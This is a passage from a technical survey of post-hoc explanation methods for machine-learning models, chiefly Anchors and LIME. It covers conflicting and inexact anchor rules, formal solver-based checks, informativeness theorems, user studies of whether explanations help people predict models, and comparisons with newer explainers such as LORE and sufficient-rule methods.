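The rule leaves out only his type of employer, his capital gain and his working hours. Almost any change to his record reverses the prediction, so Anchors has to fix nearly every feature to preserve it. The rule shows that this man is close to the boundary between the two classes, but it shows little about how the model classifies other people. Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same problem for predictions of very rare classes.

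The rule may be long partly because some copies are unrealistic, such as a husband who is female or never married. Anchors may need the conditions "male" and "married" to exclude these copies, although "husband" would make both conditions nearly redundant on real data.

Most anchors are short. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) reports anchors for five datasets, with average lengths per dataset of 1.3 to 3.3 conditions. The longest anchors had conditions on 11 of the 12 columns in the income data and all 21 in a German credit dataset.

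### Two anchors with opposite predictions

Two anchors may apply to the same input and give different predictions, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, because each anchor is very precise and submodular pick favours anchors with little overlap. If such a conflict did occur, they would warn the user and suggest a higher precision threshold.

High precision limits how many inputs can satisfy two conflicting rules. Suppose two rules predict different classes, and each applies to 10% of a population with a precision of 0.95. Every input that satisfies both must be an exception to at least one of them. Each rule's exceptions make up 0.5% of the population, so at most 1% of the population can satisfy both. Conflicts are therefore rare for any one pair of rules but still possible, and a large set of rules contains many pairs.

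In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) looked for such pairs in Ribeiro and colleagues' three datasets. They trained four kinds of model on each, generated anchors for the whole validation set, and checked every pair of rules with different predictions. All 12 combinations of model and dataset had conflicts. The table gives the share of opposing pairs that can apply to the same input.

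| Data | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.52% | 7.81% |
| Loans | 1.18% | 2.47% | 1.07% | 9.38% |
| Income | 3.27% | 4.03% | 3.61% | 7.86% |

Siala and colleagues used a logic solver to check whether any possible input satisfies both sets of conditions, so these percentages do not show how often real people fall under two conflicting rules. They excluded contradictions within a column, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30, but not impossible combinations across columns. A rule for people who have never married and a rule for husbands would count as overlapping, because marital status and relationship are separate columns. The overlaps could contain far fewer real records than the percentages suggest, or even none.

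Siala and colleagues suggest that anchors are better when the model is more accurate, since logistic regression had the most conflicts and was usually the least accurate model. The loan data don't fit this explanation. Logistic regression was right on 83.5% of the test loans and the random forest on 83.6%, yet their conflict rates were 9.38% and 1.18%. The conflicts may also arise because logistic regression's rules are broader. It produced only 50 different anchors for loans, compared with 278 for the forest, and rules that each apply to many inputs are more likely to overlap.

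The study also doesn't test Ribeiro and colleagues' point about submodular pick, because it compared all the anchors instead of a selected few. Ten anchors chosen without careful selection, five for each class, would form 25 opposing pairs. At the 4.03% conflict rate for boosted trees on the income data, about one of those pairs would conflict on average.

### Checking a rule against every possible input

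Ribeiro and colleagues introduce an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) takes this literally and argues that such a rule should pass an exact test, with no exceptions. The formula for precision is less strict and allows some exceptions. An exact rule would keep the prediction with probability 1, and *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) describes an anchor as a probabilistic version of such a rule.

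The exact test needs access to the model's inner workings. Ignatiev and colleagues translated boosted trees into logical formulas and used a solver to search for an input that satisfies the anchor but gets a different prediction. If the solver proves that there is none, the anchor holds for every possible input.

A model that sorts animals into seven classes illustrates the test. The model predicted "reptile" for a pit viper, and the anchor was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model calls it an amphibian.

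The model's scores explain why. "Amphibian" gets 0.0079 if the animal has no tail and −0.0547 if it has one. "Reptile" gets 0.0290 if the animal is venomous and −0.0445 if it isn't. The toad has no tail and isn't venomous, so the model predicts "amphibian", and the anchor mentions neither property.

To repair a rule, the program starts with the animal's full description and removes one condition at a time, as long as the solver can prove that the remaining conditions still guarantee the prediction. It tries the conditions outside the original anchor first, to keep as much of the anchor as possible. The repaired rule for the pit viper is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail". "Venomous" is unnecessary because these six conditions keep the score of every other class below −0.0445.

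Ignatiev and colleagues tested the anchors for every distinct record in five datasets. The exact rules in the table have no exceptions, and none of their conditions can be dropped.

| Data | Anchors with at least one exception | Average conditions in an anchor | Average conditions in an exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
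| COMPAS | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These results are compatible with the high precision that Ribeiro and colleagues measured, because a single exception among all possible inputs makes an anchor fail the exact test. On the rearrest data, nearly every anchor had an exception, but the anchors for Ribeiro and colleagues' boosted trees were right for 94.8% of the test cases they applied to. The two studies trained different models, so the comparison is only approximate.

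The exact test shows that readers should not treat an anchor as a logical guarantee. An exact rule does provide that guarantee, but for the German credit data it has nine conditions on average, about four times as many as an anchor.

Some of the exceptions are combinations of values that could never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) repeated this kind of test but excluded these combinations, using background knowledge extracted from the data. LIME, SHAP and Anchors still gave some incorrect explanations on most datasets, and most of the correct ones contained unnecessary conditions.

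For a single decision tree, one can compute a rule's exact precision instead of only looking for an exception. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) do this in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* by counting the inputs that follow each path through the tree. In their example, fixing one feature leaves 16 combinations of the other two, and 15 of them keep the prediction. If all combinations are equally likely, the one-condition rule has a precision of 15/16, or 0.9375. In this example, a rule without exceptions needs two conditions.

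In a comparison with such rules, those from Anchors were neither reliably precise nor short. They often included features that the tree hadn't used for the input being explained. This is a disadvantage of treating the tree as a black box, since a sampling method has no access to the path an input took.

### What an anchor lets a reader rule out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that what an anchor reveals about a model's predictions for other inputs depends on what the reader already knows about the model.

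$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. Once the reader knows the prediction for an input, only the models that make that prediction remain, and these form the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation may exclude more models, which leaves a smaller set, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.

Excluding a few models isn't enough for an explanation to be *informative*. Take a random sample $S$ of $n$ inputs and list all the combinations of outputs that the models in each set could give on it. Write $\mathcal{F}|_S$ for such a list. The explanation is informative for that sample size if it has some chance of shortening the list:

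$$\Pr_S\left(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right)>0$$

This requirement is easy to meet. An explanation that determines the prediction in even a tiny region meets it, because a random input might fall there, but one that only repeats the prediction does not.

Günther and colleagues proved three results about anchors for tables of numbers, assuming that the reader knows the rule and its exact precision on real data:

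- If the precision is below 1 and the model may be a decision tree of any depth, the anchor is uninformative for every sample size.
- If the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, the anchor is informative for large enough samples.
- If the precision is exactly 1, the anchor is informative whatever the depth.

The first result means that if 1,000 applicants satisfy a rule with a precision of 0.95, the reader can't exclude any combination of predictions for them. A deep enough tree can put each applicant in a tiny region of its own and give all 1,000 the opposite of the rule's prediction. These regions can be so small that they hardly affect the precision, and the tree can adjust its predictions elsewhere to bring the precision back to exactly 0.95.

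A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ regions, and if a sample uses them all, the precision can't be adjusted. When a rule has a precision of 1, the reader knows the prediction for practically everyone who satisfies it.

Showing more anchors doesn't help, because the first result also holds for any finite number of anchors that don't overlap. The researchers proved similar results for SHAP, gradients and counterfactual explanations, which show a changed input that gets a different prediction.

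The theorem concerns certainty, which most uses of an anchor don't require. In the example, the tree has tiny regions fitted to the same applicants on whom the reader wants to test the rule. If the model is already fixed and 100 new applicants who satisfy the rule arrive at random, about 95 of them should get the stated prediction. The chance that all 100 get the opposite one is $0.05^{100}$, or about $10^{-130}$, but under the theorem this still counts as a possibility that the reader can't exclude. Günther and colleagues leave extending the theorem to high-probability conclusions for future research, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging or exploring data.

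The result matters more for a person contesting a single decision. Someone who satisfies the rule may want to know what would happen if one other detail changed, but the anchor gives only an average over many people. Their own case could be an exception, and the anchor doesn't show where the exceptions are.

The two favourable results are also hard to use, because sampling can't establish that a precision is exactly 1. However many sampled copies keep the prediction, the next one might not. Proving that the precision is exactly 1 requires an exact method with access to the model.

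A known limit on a tree's depth may be too high to help. If each of the 400 boosted trees in Ribeiro and colleagues' model had three levels, rewriting them all as a single tree would give a depth of at most 1,200. Anchors would then count as informative, but the argument in the proof would need a sample of about $2^{1200}$ inputs.

### Making anchors hold more often

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest raising the threshold when anchors conflict. This reduces the number of exceptions but doesn't remove the causes of misleading rules. At a threshold of 0.99, "very" would drop out of the rule at its seventh occurrence instead of its fifth. A higher threshold also requires more model calls and tends to produce longer rules.

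For tabular data, the choice of value ranges can determine whether a precise rule exists. Suppose a model rejects every loan applicant with a credit score below 660, and one of the ranges runs from 649 to 699. If scores are spread evenly, 22% of the people in that range are below 660. For an approved applicant with a score of 680, no rule can have a precision above 0.78, whatever other columns it names.

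Lopardo and colleagues describe a remedy by Delaunay and colleagues (2020), who choose the ranges by the minimum description length principle. This method adds a boundary only if the better separation of the classes justifies the extra complexity. In the loan example, it should place a boundary near 660, and the range from 660 upwards would then be an anchor by itself. The method divides each column separately, so it may miss a boundary that matters only in combination with another column.

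Delaunay and colleagues also propose text rules that can require a word to be absent. A rule such as "'good' is present and 'not' is absent" would exclude "The food is not good". Finding out that the second condition matters requires testing copies of the text with words added, but replacing words with "UNK" only removes them.

If the model's structure is available, a solver can check and repair anchors. In Ignatiev and colleagues' tests on boosted trees, checking an anchor took 0.05 to 1.33 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, and repairing one took 0.12 to 8.26 seconds. This method is no longer model-agnostic, and the repaired anchors are usually longer.

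A user without access to the model's structure can test an anchor on real data by running the model on every available record that satisfies the rule. This takes one model call per record and would quickly show that the rule "good" fails in the "very good" example. The test is weak for narrow rules. If an anchor applies to 5% of 1,000 records, only 50 records test it, and even if all 50 get the stated prediction, the user can be 95% confident only that the precision is above 0.94. The nine-condition income rule may match hardly any records.

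## Do the explanations help people predict and judge a model?

People can misread an accurate explanation, so researchers have also tested whether LIME and Anchors help people understand a model. The crowd workers who compared and repaired newsgroups classifiers only had to recognise words that had nothing to do with religion. Other studies set harder tasks, such as finding a flaw in a classifier or predicting its output on new inputs.

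### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They chose 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a logistic regression on them using features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

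The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each student first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had identified snow or the background as a possible feature.

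| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The 12 students who mentioned snow before seeing the explanations also suggested other patterns. Afterward, students were much more certain that snow was the deciding feature.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. The study also had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they looked again. Because every student judged a bad classifier, the fall in trust doesn't show that explanations help people tell bad classifiers from good ones. Explanations might make people more suspicious of any classifier.

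The flaw was also unusually easy to find. Snow is plainly visible, everyone knows it isn't part of a wolf, and both mistakes suggested it was the cause. A blurred background or a faint mark from a scanner would be much harder to recognise as the cause of a prediction.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned one of two groups that the training data might contain misleading signals. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions.

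Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect that a classifier relied on a misleading signal. With it, only TCAV helped, and only when the signal was visible. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, so the user must already suspect a particular signal.

The study did not include LIME. The most similar method it tested was SmoothGrad, which also highlights the important parts of an image but needs the model's gradients. LIME probably has the same difficulty, because an explanation can highlight a misleading signal only if the input contains it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise people who suspect a particular signal to explain inputs that include it. The husky study met this condition, since the ten photographs shown to students included animals in snow.

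### Simulated readers

In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether an explanation of one prediction helps a person predict the model's other outputs. They began with simulated users on the income, rearrest and loan datasets, using three kinds of model for each dataset.

The simulated user of an anchor predicts only when the rule applies. For LIME, the researchers had to decide when a user would rely on the weights. Their first version applied each set of weights to every test case. This version's precision ranged from 65.7% to 81.0% across the nine combinations of data and model, compared with 93.4% to 99.7% for anchors.

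The anchor user, however, answered far fewer questions than the LIME user. For boosted trees on the income data, an average anchor applied to 9.7% of the test cases and was right for 96.2% of those, so it gave a correct prediction for about 9% of all cases. The LIME user answered every case and was right for 81.0%. If the anchor user had to guess between the two classes on the remaining cases, they would be right about 54% of the time overall. Anchors therefore suit a reader who prefers leaving a case unanswered to getting it wrong, but a reader who has to answer every case is better off with weights.

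The second LIME user predicted only when the probability was above a threshold. The researchers tuned the thresholds on the test data to equalise precision, as they did in their comparison using submodular pick. The thresholds ranged from 67% to 91%, and a real user could not know them.

At equal precision, neither method applied to more cases on every dataset. On the income data, LIME applied to about twice as many cases as anchors with all three models (20.2% against 9.7% for boosted trees). On the loan data, anchors applied to two to three times as many cases as LIME (28.4% against 9.1% for boosted trees). On the rearrest data, LIME applied to more cases with two of the models and anchors with the third.

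Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that LIME could not outperform Anchors even with thresholds that no real user could find. The results suggest that LIME's weights contain about as much useful information as Anchors' rules, and that the weights' main weakness is that it is unclear which inputs they cover.

### Twenty-six students

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the income and rearrest models, each student looked at ten predictions without explanations and tried to predict the model's output for ten random test cases. They predicted the output for ten new cases after seeing one explanation, and did so again after seeing a second. Each student used LIME for one dataset and Anchors for the other.

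The students also predicted how a visual question-answering model would answer 20 questions about each of two pictures, before and after seeing explanations. They chose from five possible answers. Half the students used LIME for the first picture and Anchors for the second, and the other half did the reverse.

The researchers told the students to make a prediction only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". In the table, precision is the share of the students' predictions that were right. The share answered, which the paper calls perceived coverage, is the share of cases they made a prediction for. Times are averages per prediction.

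| Task | Precision: LIME | Precision: Anchors | Answered: LIME | Answered: Anchors | Time: LIME | Time: Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 s | 13.0 s |
| Income, two explanations | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 s | 10.5 s |
| Rearrest, one explanation | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 s | 14.4 s |
| Rearrest, two explanations | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 s | 19.2 s |
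| First picture | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 s | 5.4 s |
| Second picture | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 s | 3.7 s |

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that anchors let people predict a model more precisely and with less effort. Students were faster with anchors on every task, which supports the claim about effort, but they were more precise with anchors in only four of the six comparisons. On the rearrest data, they were about as precise with one LIME explanation as with one anchor (98.1% and 97.8%). On the income data, they were slightly more precise with two LIME explanations than with two anchors (89.9% and 87.4%).

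These small differences mean little because they are based on few predictions. If half the students used each method on a dataset, 13 students made at most 130 predictions per round, and the 97.8% for one anchor on the rearrest data comes from only about 32 of them. The small samples may also explain why a second LIME explanation raised precision by 22 points on the income data but lowered it by 25 points on the rearrest data.

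The "I don't know" option strongly affects how the methods compare. Multiplying precision by the share of cases answered gives the approximate share of all cases that students predicted correctly, and LIME was ahead on this measure in every row. After one explanation on the income data, students using LIME were right on 61% of cases and wrong on 28%, while those using anchors were right on 43% and made no mistakes. After two explanations, the LIME group was right on 71% of cases and the anchors group on 54%, and both were wrong on about 8%.

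For the first picture, LIME's explanations made students more willing to answer questions without making their answers more reliable, which is the problem Anchors was designed to solve. Before seeing any explanations, students answered 39.8% of the questions with a precision of 61.5%. With LIME, they answered 71.5%, but their precision fell to 57.5%.

It's less clear that students with anchors answered only when a rule applied. In the simulations, an average income anchor applied to between 7.6% and 10.7% of test cases, depending on the model, but students answered 43.1% of cases after seeing one anchor. The rules they saw may have been much broader than average, or the students may also have used what they learned from the ten example predictions.

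In a poll afterwards, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to do better with LIME, but they were more precise with anchors. Many students said that a rule was easier to apply than a set of weights, especially when they had to combine several explanations.

### Tests without "I don't know"

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a stricter test of five explanation methods, including LIME and Anchors. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The models were neural networks that classified film reviews and income records.

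In the *forward* test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. In the *counterfactual* test, participants saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted its output for an edited version. They did this first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

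Participants had to answer every question. The researchers also chose inputs so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, so participants could not succeed by always predicting the true answer. Ribeiro and colleagues' study lacked this safeguard. Their students reached a precision of 83.1% on the rearrest data without explanations, possibly in part because they could guess who would be rearrested.

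The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The first two rows combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Responses | Accuracy before | Change with LIME | Change with Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income records | 70.7% | +11.3 | +5.0 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Forward test | 69.7% | +5.7 | +0.9 |
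| Counterfactual test | 63.1% | +5.3 | +5.7 |

Only LIME's gain on the income records was statistically significant (p = 0.014). The margins of error were about ±8 to 11 points, so the other results are compatible with either no effect or a useful one.

This is weak evidence that LIME is better than Anchors. LIME's gain on the income records was about six points larger, but with such wide margins of error, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Hase and Bansal tested ten combinations of method and data. If none had a real effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The study does show that neither explanation made the model's output on film reviews dramatically easier to predict.

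One of the reviews shows why an anchor may not help in the counterfactual test. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". The edited version began "A teary film", so the anchor no longer applied, and a careful reader could only guess the new prediction. LIME was no more useful, because it gave five words weights below 0.04 in size, while the starting value of its formula was 0.91, so nothing suggested that the edits would change the prediction to negative. After participants saw explanations from the various methods, they gave only 7 correct responses out of 13.

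LIME did better with "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model also rated as positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a negative weight to "sucks". The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept both positive words, so a reader could reasonably expect the prediction to stay the same. With LIME or another method that compares the review to a typical example, five of six responses were correct, up from three of six.

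*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the human participants with a machine-learning model and found the same order. After training on 16 examples, this model predicted the black box's output with 94.2% accuracy using LIME, 89.2% using Anchors and 82.3% without explanations. But it received an explanation of the same input whose output it had to predict, and LIME's weights can then reveal the answer. To avoid this, Hase and Bansal used different inputs for the explanations and the questions in their forward test.

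Hase and Bansal showed every participant the same inputs, so they did not use submodular pick to choose examples for LIME or Anchors. They acknowledge that submodular pick might have improved both methods' results in the forward test. Ribeiro and colleagues' simulations suggest that Anchors would have gained more.

### When rules work better than weights

A more recent experiment suggests that the model and the task determine whether people do better with rules or weights. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people recruited online to predict how a neural network would classify either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. Participants saw weights from a linear formula, rules in the form of a small decision tree, or a mixture of the two. The researchers called the classes Type 1 and Type 2 so that people could not rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

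People predicted the mushroom model's output correctly 78.7% of the time with rules on the screen and 65.6% with weights on the screen. For the wine model, people who had learned from weights were right 72.3% of the time once the explanation was hidden, compared with 63.9% for those who had learned from rules.

The researchers think this is partly because the mushroom data contain more non-linear relationships, which a tree can represent but a sum of weights can't, as with "not bad". The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, which may have made it easier to use.

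Hiding the rules, so that participants had to rely on memory, reduced accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. People may find it easier to remember that alcohol counts in a wine's favour than to remember several exact thresholds. This could help explain why Anchors added less than one point in Hase and Bansal's forward test, where participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples and some said this was difficult.

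People found it harder to change the model's answer than to predict it. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked them to alter one attribute of a wine so that the model would change its answer, they succeeded 43.6% of the time after learning from weights and 26.8% after learning from rules. For mushrooms, the difference between weights and rules was not significant.

The experiment did not test LIME or Anchors. Participants saw explanations of the whole model, and a decision tree covers every input, so they never had to decide whether an explanation applied to a new case. Anchors should have their greatest advantage in that decision. The researchers also excluded 300 other people who failed a simple comprehension test, so the results may overstate how well the general public would use either kind of explanation.

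### Understanding, confidence and trust

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for testing what they learned from it. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. LIME scored 4.78 for film reviews and 5.36 for income records, and Anchors scored 3.86 and 4.99. But they found no evidence that people who rated an explanation higher were more likely to answer the counterfactual question correctly. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

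Their participants rated LIME above Anchors, while most of Ribeiro and colleagues' students preferred Anchors. But the two groups answered different questions. One was about seeing why a model made a prediction, and the other was about how easy an explanation is to apply to the next prediction. LIME's list of weights may seem more informative even if it takes longer to use.

Readers' confidence can be just as misleading. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants answered questions about what an explanation included and what it left out. Those who understood the explanations better were not necessarily better at judging when their answers were right. LIME's readers face a similar risk if they apply its weights to an input far from the one explained, as do readers of an anchor if they assume the prediction reverses when one of the conditions fails.

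Trust is harder to interpret because the right amount depends on the model. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues studied this with five tools, including LIME and Anchors. In studies with 818 non-experts, they asked participants whether a model would approve a person's loan, which feature mattered most and which factors counted for or against approval. They also asked whether the model was fair and how much participants trusted it.

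People who understood a biased model better trusted it less, mainly because they were more likely to notice the bias. In the husky study, trust also fell as more students noticed the snow. A tool that raises trust in a biased model may therefore be hiding the model's faults.

The comprehension questions suit LIME better than Anchors because they cover the importance and direction of features. Questions about when a prediction would stay the same would favour Anchors. The scores therefore partly measure whether a tool displays the information the researchers chose to ask about.

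Kaufman and colleagues also changed the displays to test whether design affects trust. Making the model fairer increased trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing the display so that people noticed less bias increased trust by 0.19 standard deviations, although the model was just as biased as before and people understood it almost as well.

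## How do newer explainers compare with LIME and Anchors?

Researchers usually test a new explainer against an established baseline. LIME and Anchors are common choices because both have public code and need only a model's outputs, so they can run on whatever model the new method explains. They also represent the two main forms of explanation, weights (LIME) and rules (Anchors).

Seven years after the Anchors paper, Siala and colleagues reused its experiments, rebuilding the models with the original settings to look for conflicting rules.

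Agreement with a baseline such as LIME does not show that an explanation is correct. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and others in which six attribution methods explained the same predictions on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between their explanations was below 0.5. A new explainer that disagrees with LIME could therefore be better or worse, and researchers need some other measure to find out which.

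### Rules from a small decision tree

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, presented LORE, which replaces LIME's linear formula with a decision tree. It explains a row of a table as follows:

1. A genetic algorithm creates about 1,000 artificial records near the input. It starts from copies of the input, swaps values between pairs of records and replaces other values at random. Over ten generations, it favours records that are close to the input. One run looks for records with the input's class, and a second run looks for records with the opposite class.
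2. LORE trains a decision tree on these records, using the black box's outputs as the answers.
3. The path that the input follows through the tree becomes the rule. LORE also returns the paths to the opposite class that the input comes closest to satisfying. These are counterfactual rules, which show what would have to change.

For one person in the German credit data, LORE's rule had four conditions: a credit amount above 836, home ownership, no other debtors and a "critical" credit history. Its counterfactual rules showed that the prediction would reverse if either the amount were 836 or less or the credit history were "all paid back". The anchor for the same person had only two conditions, the critical credit history and a loan of up to 18 months, but it did not show what would reverse the prediction.

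LORE probably needs more model calls than LIME. Two runs with 500 records each and ten generations make up to about 10,000 calls, while LIME usually makes 5,000.

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with LIME on the income, COMPAS and German credit data, using three kinds of black box. Their "hit" score is the share of inputs to which the surrogate and the black box assign the same class. LORE scored higher in six of the nine combinations of dataset and black box, with its largest lead for a random forest on COMPAS (0.941 against 0.826). LIME scored higher in the other three, including the neural networks on German credit (1.000 against 0.980) and income (0.998 against 0.918).

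The researchers tried LIME explanations of two to ten features and kept the best score, which favored LIME. But the hit score covers only the input itself. Their fidelity measure covers more cases, and LORE did better on it, but it tests each surrogate on the same artificial records used to train it. LORE's records lie close to the input and LIME's are widely scattered, so their fidelity scores come from different tests.

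LORE's rules had similar precision to those of Anchors and larger coverage. LORE had a small advantage in this comparison because it drew its random values from the test set, which the researchers also used to measure coverage. Although LORE has settings, such as the number of records and generations, the researchers fixed these in advance and describe it as parameter-free, in contrast to Anchors, which has a precision threshold.

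A later benchmark, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), found almost no difference between LORE and LIME in how well their explanations reproduced the black box's predictions. Several of LORE's inventors worked on the benchmark. The table gives the averages over 50 test records.

| Data and model | LIME | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
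| Income, XGBoost | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.978 |
| Income, CatBoost | 0.960 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| German credit, logistic regression | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.730 |
| German credit, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.802 |
| German credit, CatBoost | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.620 |

LIME and LORE are within 0.03 of each other in every row. Anchors matches them on the income data but does much worse on German credit.

A lower precision threshold may explain much of that gap. Bodria and colleagues report a minimum precision of 0.40, while the Anchors paper used 0.95. With a 5% chance of error, four matching copies in a row are enough to accept a rule at 0.40, compared with 59 at 0.95. If the fidelity test used the 0.40 threshold, Anchors could return rules that are wrong more often than right.

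### Measuring sufficiency on real data

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, keep the aim of Anchors, a rule that is enough for the prediction, but estimate precision from the training data instead of altered copies. For a set of columns $S$, they ask how likely the prediction $y$ is when only those columns have the input's values:

$$\mathrm{SDP}_S(y;x)=P\left(Y=y\mid X_S=x_S\right)$$

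The method looks for the smallest set of columns whose same decision probability (SDP) is at least $\pi$, with $\pi$ set at 0.9. It then widens each value into a range, making the ranges as large as possible while the SDP stays above $\pi$ at every point inside them.

That last requirement is stricter than an anchor's, because an anchor's precision is an average. Suppose a model accepts everyone up to age 70 and rejects everyone older, and 5% of adults are over 70. The rule "adult" has a precision of 0.95 and could qualify as an anchor. A minimal sufficient rule would have to exclude everyone over 70, because the model rejects them.

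Amoukou and Brunel use a random forest to estimate the SDP. When a tree splits on a column outside $S$, the record goes down both branches, and the method uses the training records that end up in the same leaves. The method searches only the ten columns that the forest uses most, so there are 1,024 possible sets. The forest sets its own boundaries, so numerical columns don't need ranges fixed in advance.

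The researchers compared these rules with anchors on the COMPAS dataset, a health survey and data on employees who leave their jobs. They used both methods to explain the same random forest and tested the rules on held-out records.

| Data | Method | Precision | Rule coverage | Average conditions | Most conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Sufficient rules | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 7 |
| COMPAS | Anchors | 0.92 | 0.23 | 1.83 | 11 |
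| Health survey | Sufficient rules | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1.3 | 7 |
| Health survey | Anchors | 0.96 | 0.31 | 1.8 | 16 |
| Employees | Sufficient rules | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 9 |
| Employees | Anchors | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 21 |

Amoukou and Brunel conclude that their rules consistently outperform anchors. Their rules do have consistently higher coverage, but precision is tied on the employee data, where the anchors are also shorter, averaging less than one condition. Many of these anchors were therefore empty. The forest probably predicts that nearly every employee will stay, so most of them need no condition.

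On the health data, most rules from both methods had only one condition (71% of the anchors and 78% of the sufficient rules). Long rules were more common among the anchors, 5.5% of which had more than five conditions, compared with 0.4% of the sufficient rules.

The test suited the new method because the model being explained was already a forest. The method could reuse the model's own splits, while Anchors had to find the same boundaries by sampling. The new method can explain any other model by training a forest on that model's predictions, so a test on a neural network would show how much reusing the splits helped.

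Amoukou and Brunel also tested LIME on artificial data where the relevant columns were known. The table had 100 columns, and the output was $X_1+X_2$ when $X_5$ was zero or less and $X_3+X_4$ otherwise, so each output depended on three columns. They trained a random forest that learned this almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 99%), then used each explainer to identify the three columns for each record. Sufficient explanations found 99% of them, SHAP 73% and LIME 50%.

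LIME's result follows from how it samples tabular data. By default, it draws a new range for every column, so $X_5$ is positive in about half the copies, whatever its value in the record. Across all the copies, $X_1$ and $X_2$ therefore matter as much as $X_3$ and $X_4$, while $X_5$ has no average effect. If LIME selects three of the first four columns, half of its selections are correct on average. LIME correctly describes the forest over its wide neighbourhood, but its explanation is misleading about which columns decided this one prediction.

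### A solver instead of a search

Anchors adds conditions one at a time and may miss the best combination. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the whole problem to a constraint solver, a program that looks for the best solution within stated limits. The black box labels a sample of random inputs, and the solver searches for the rule of at most $k$ conditions that makes the fewest mistakes on that sample.

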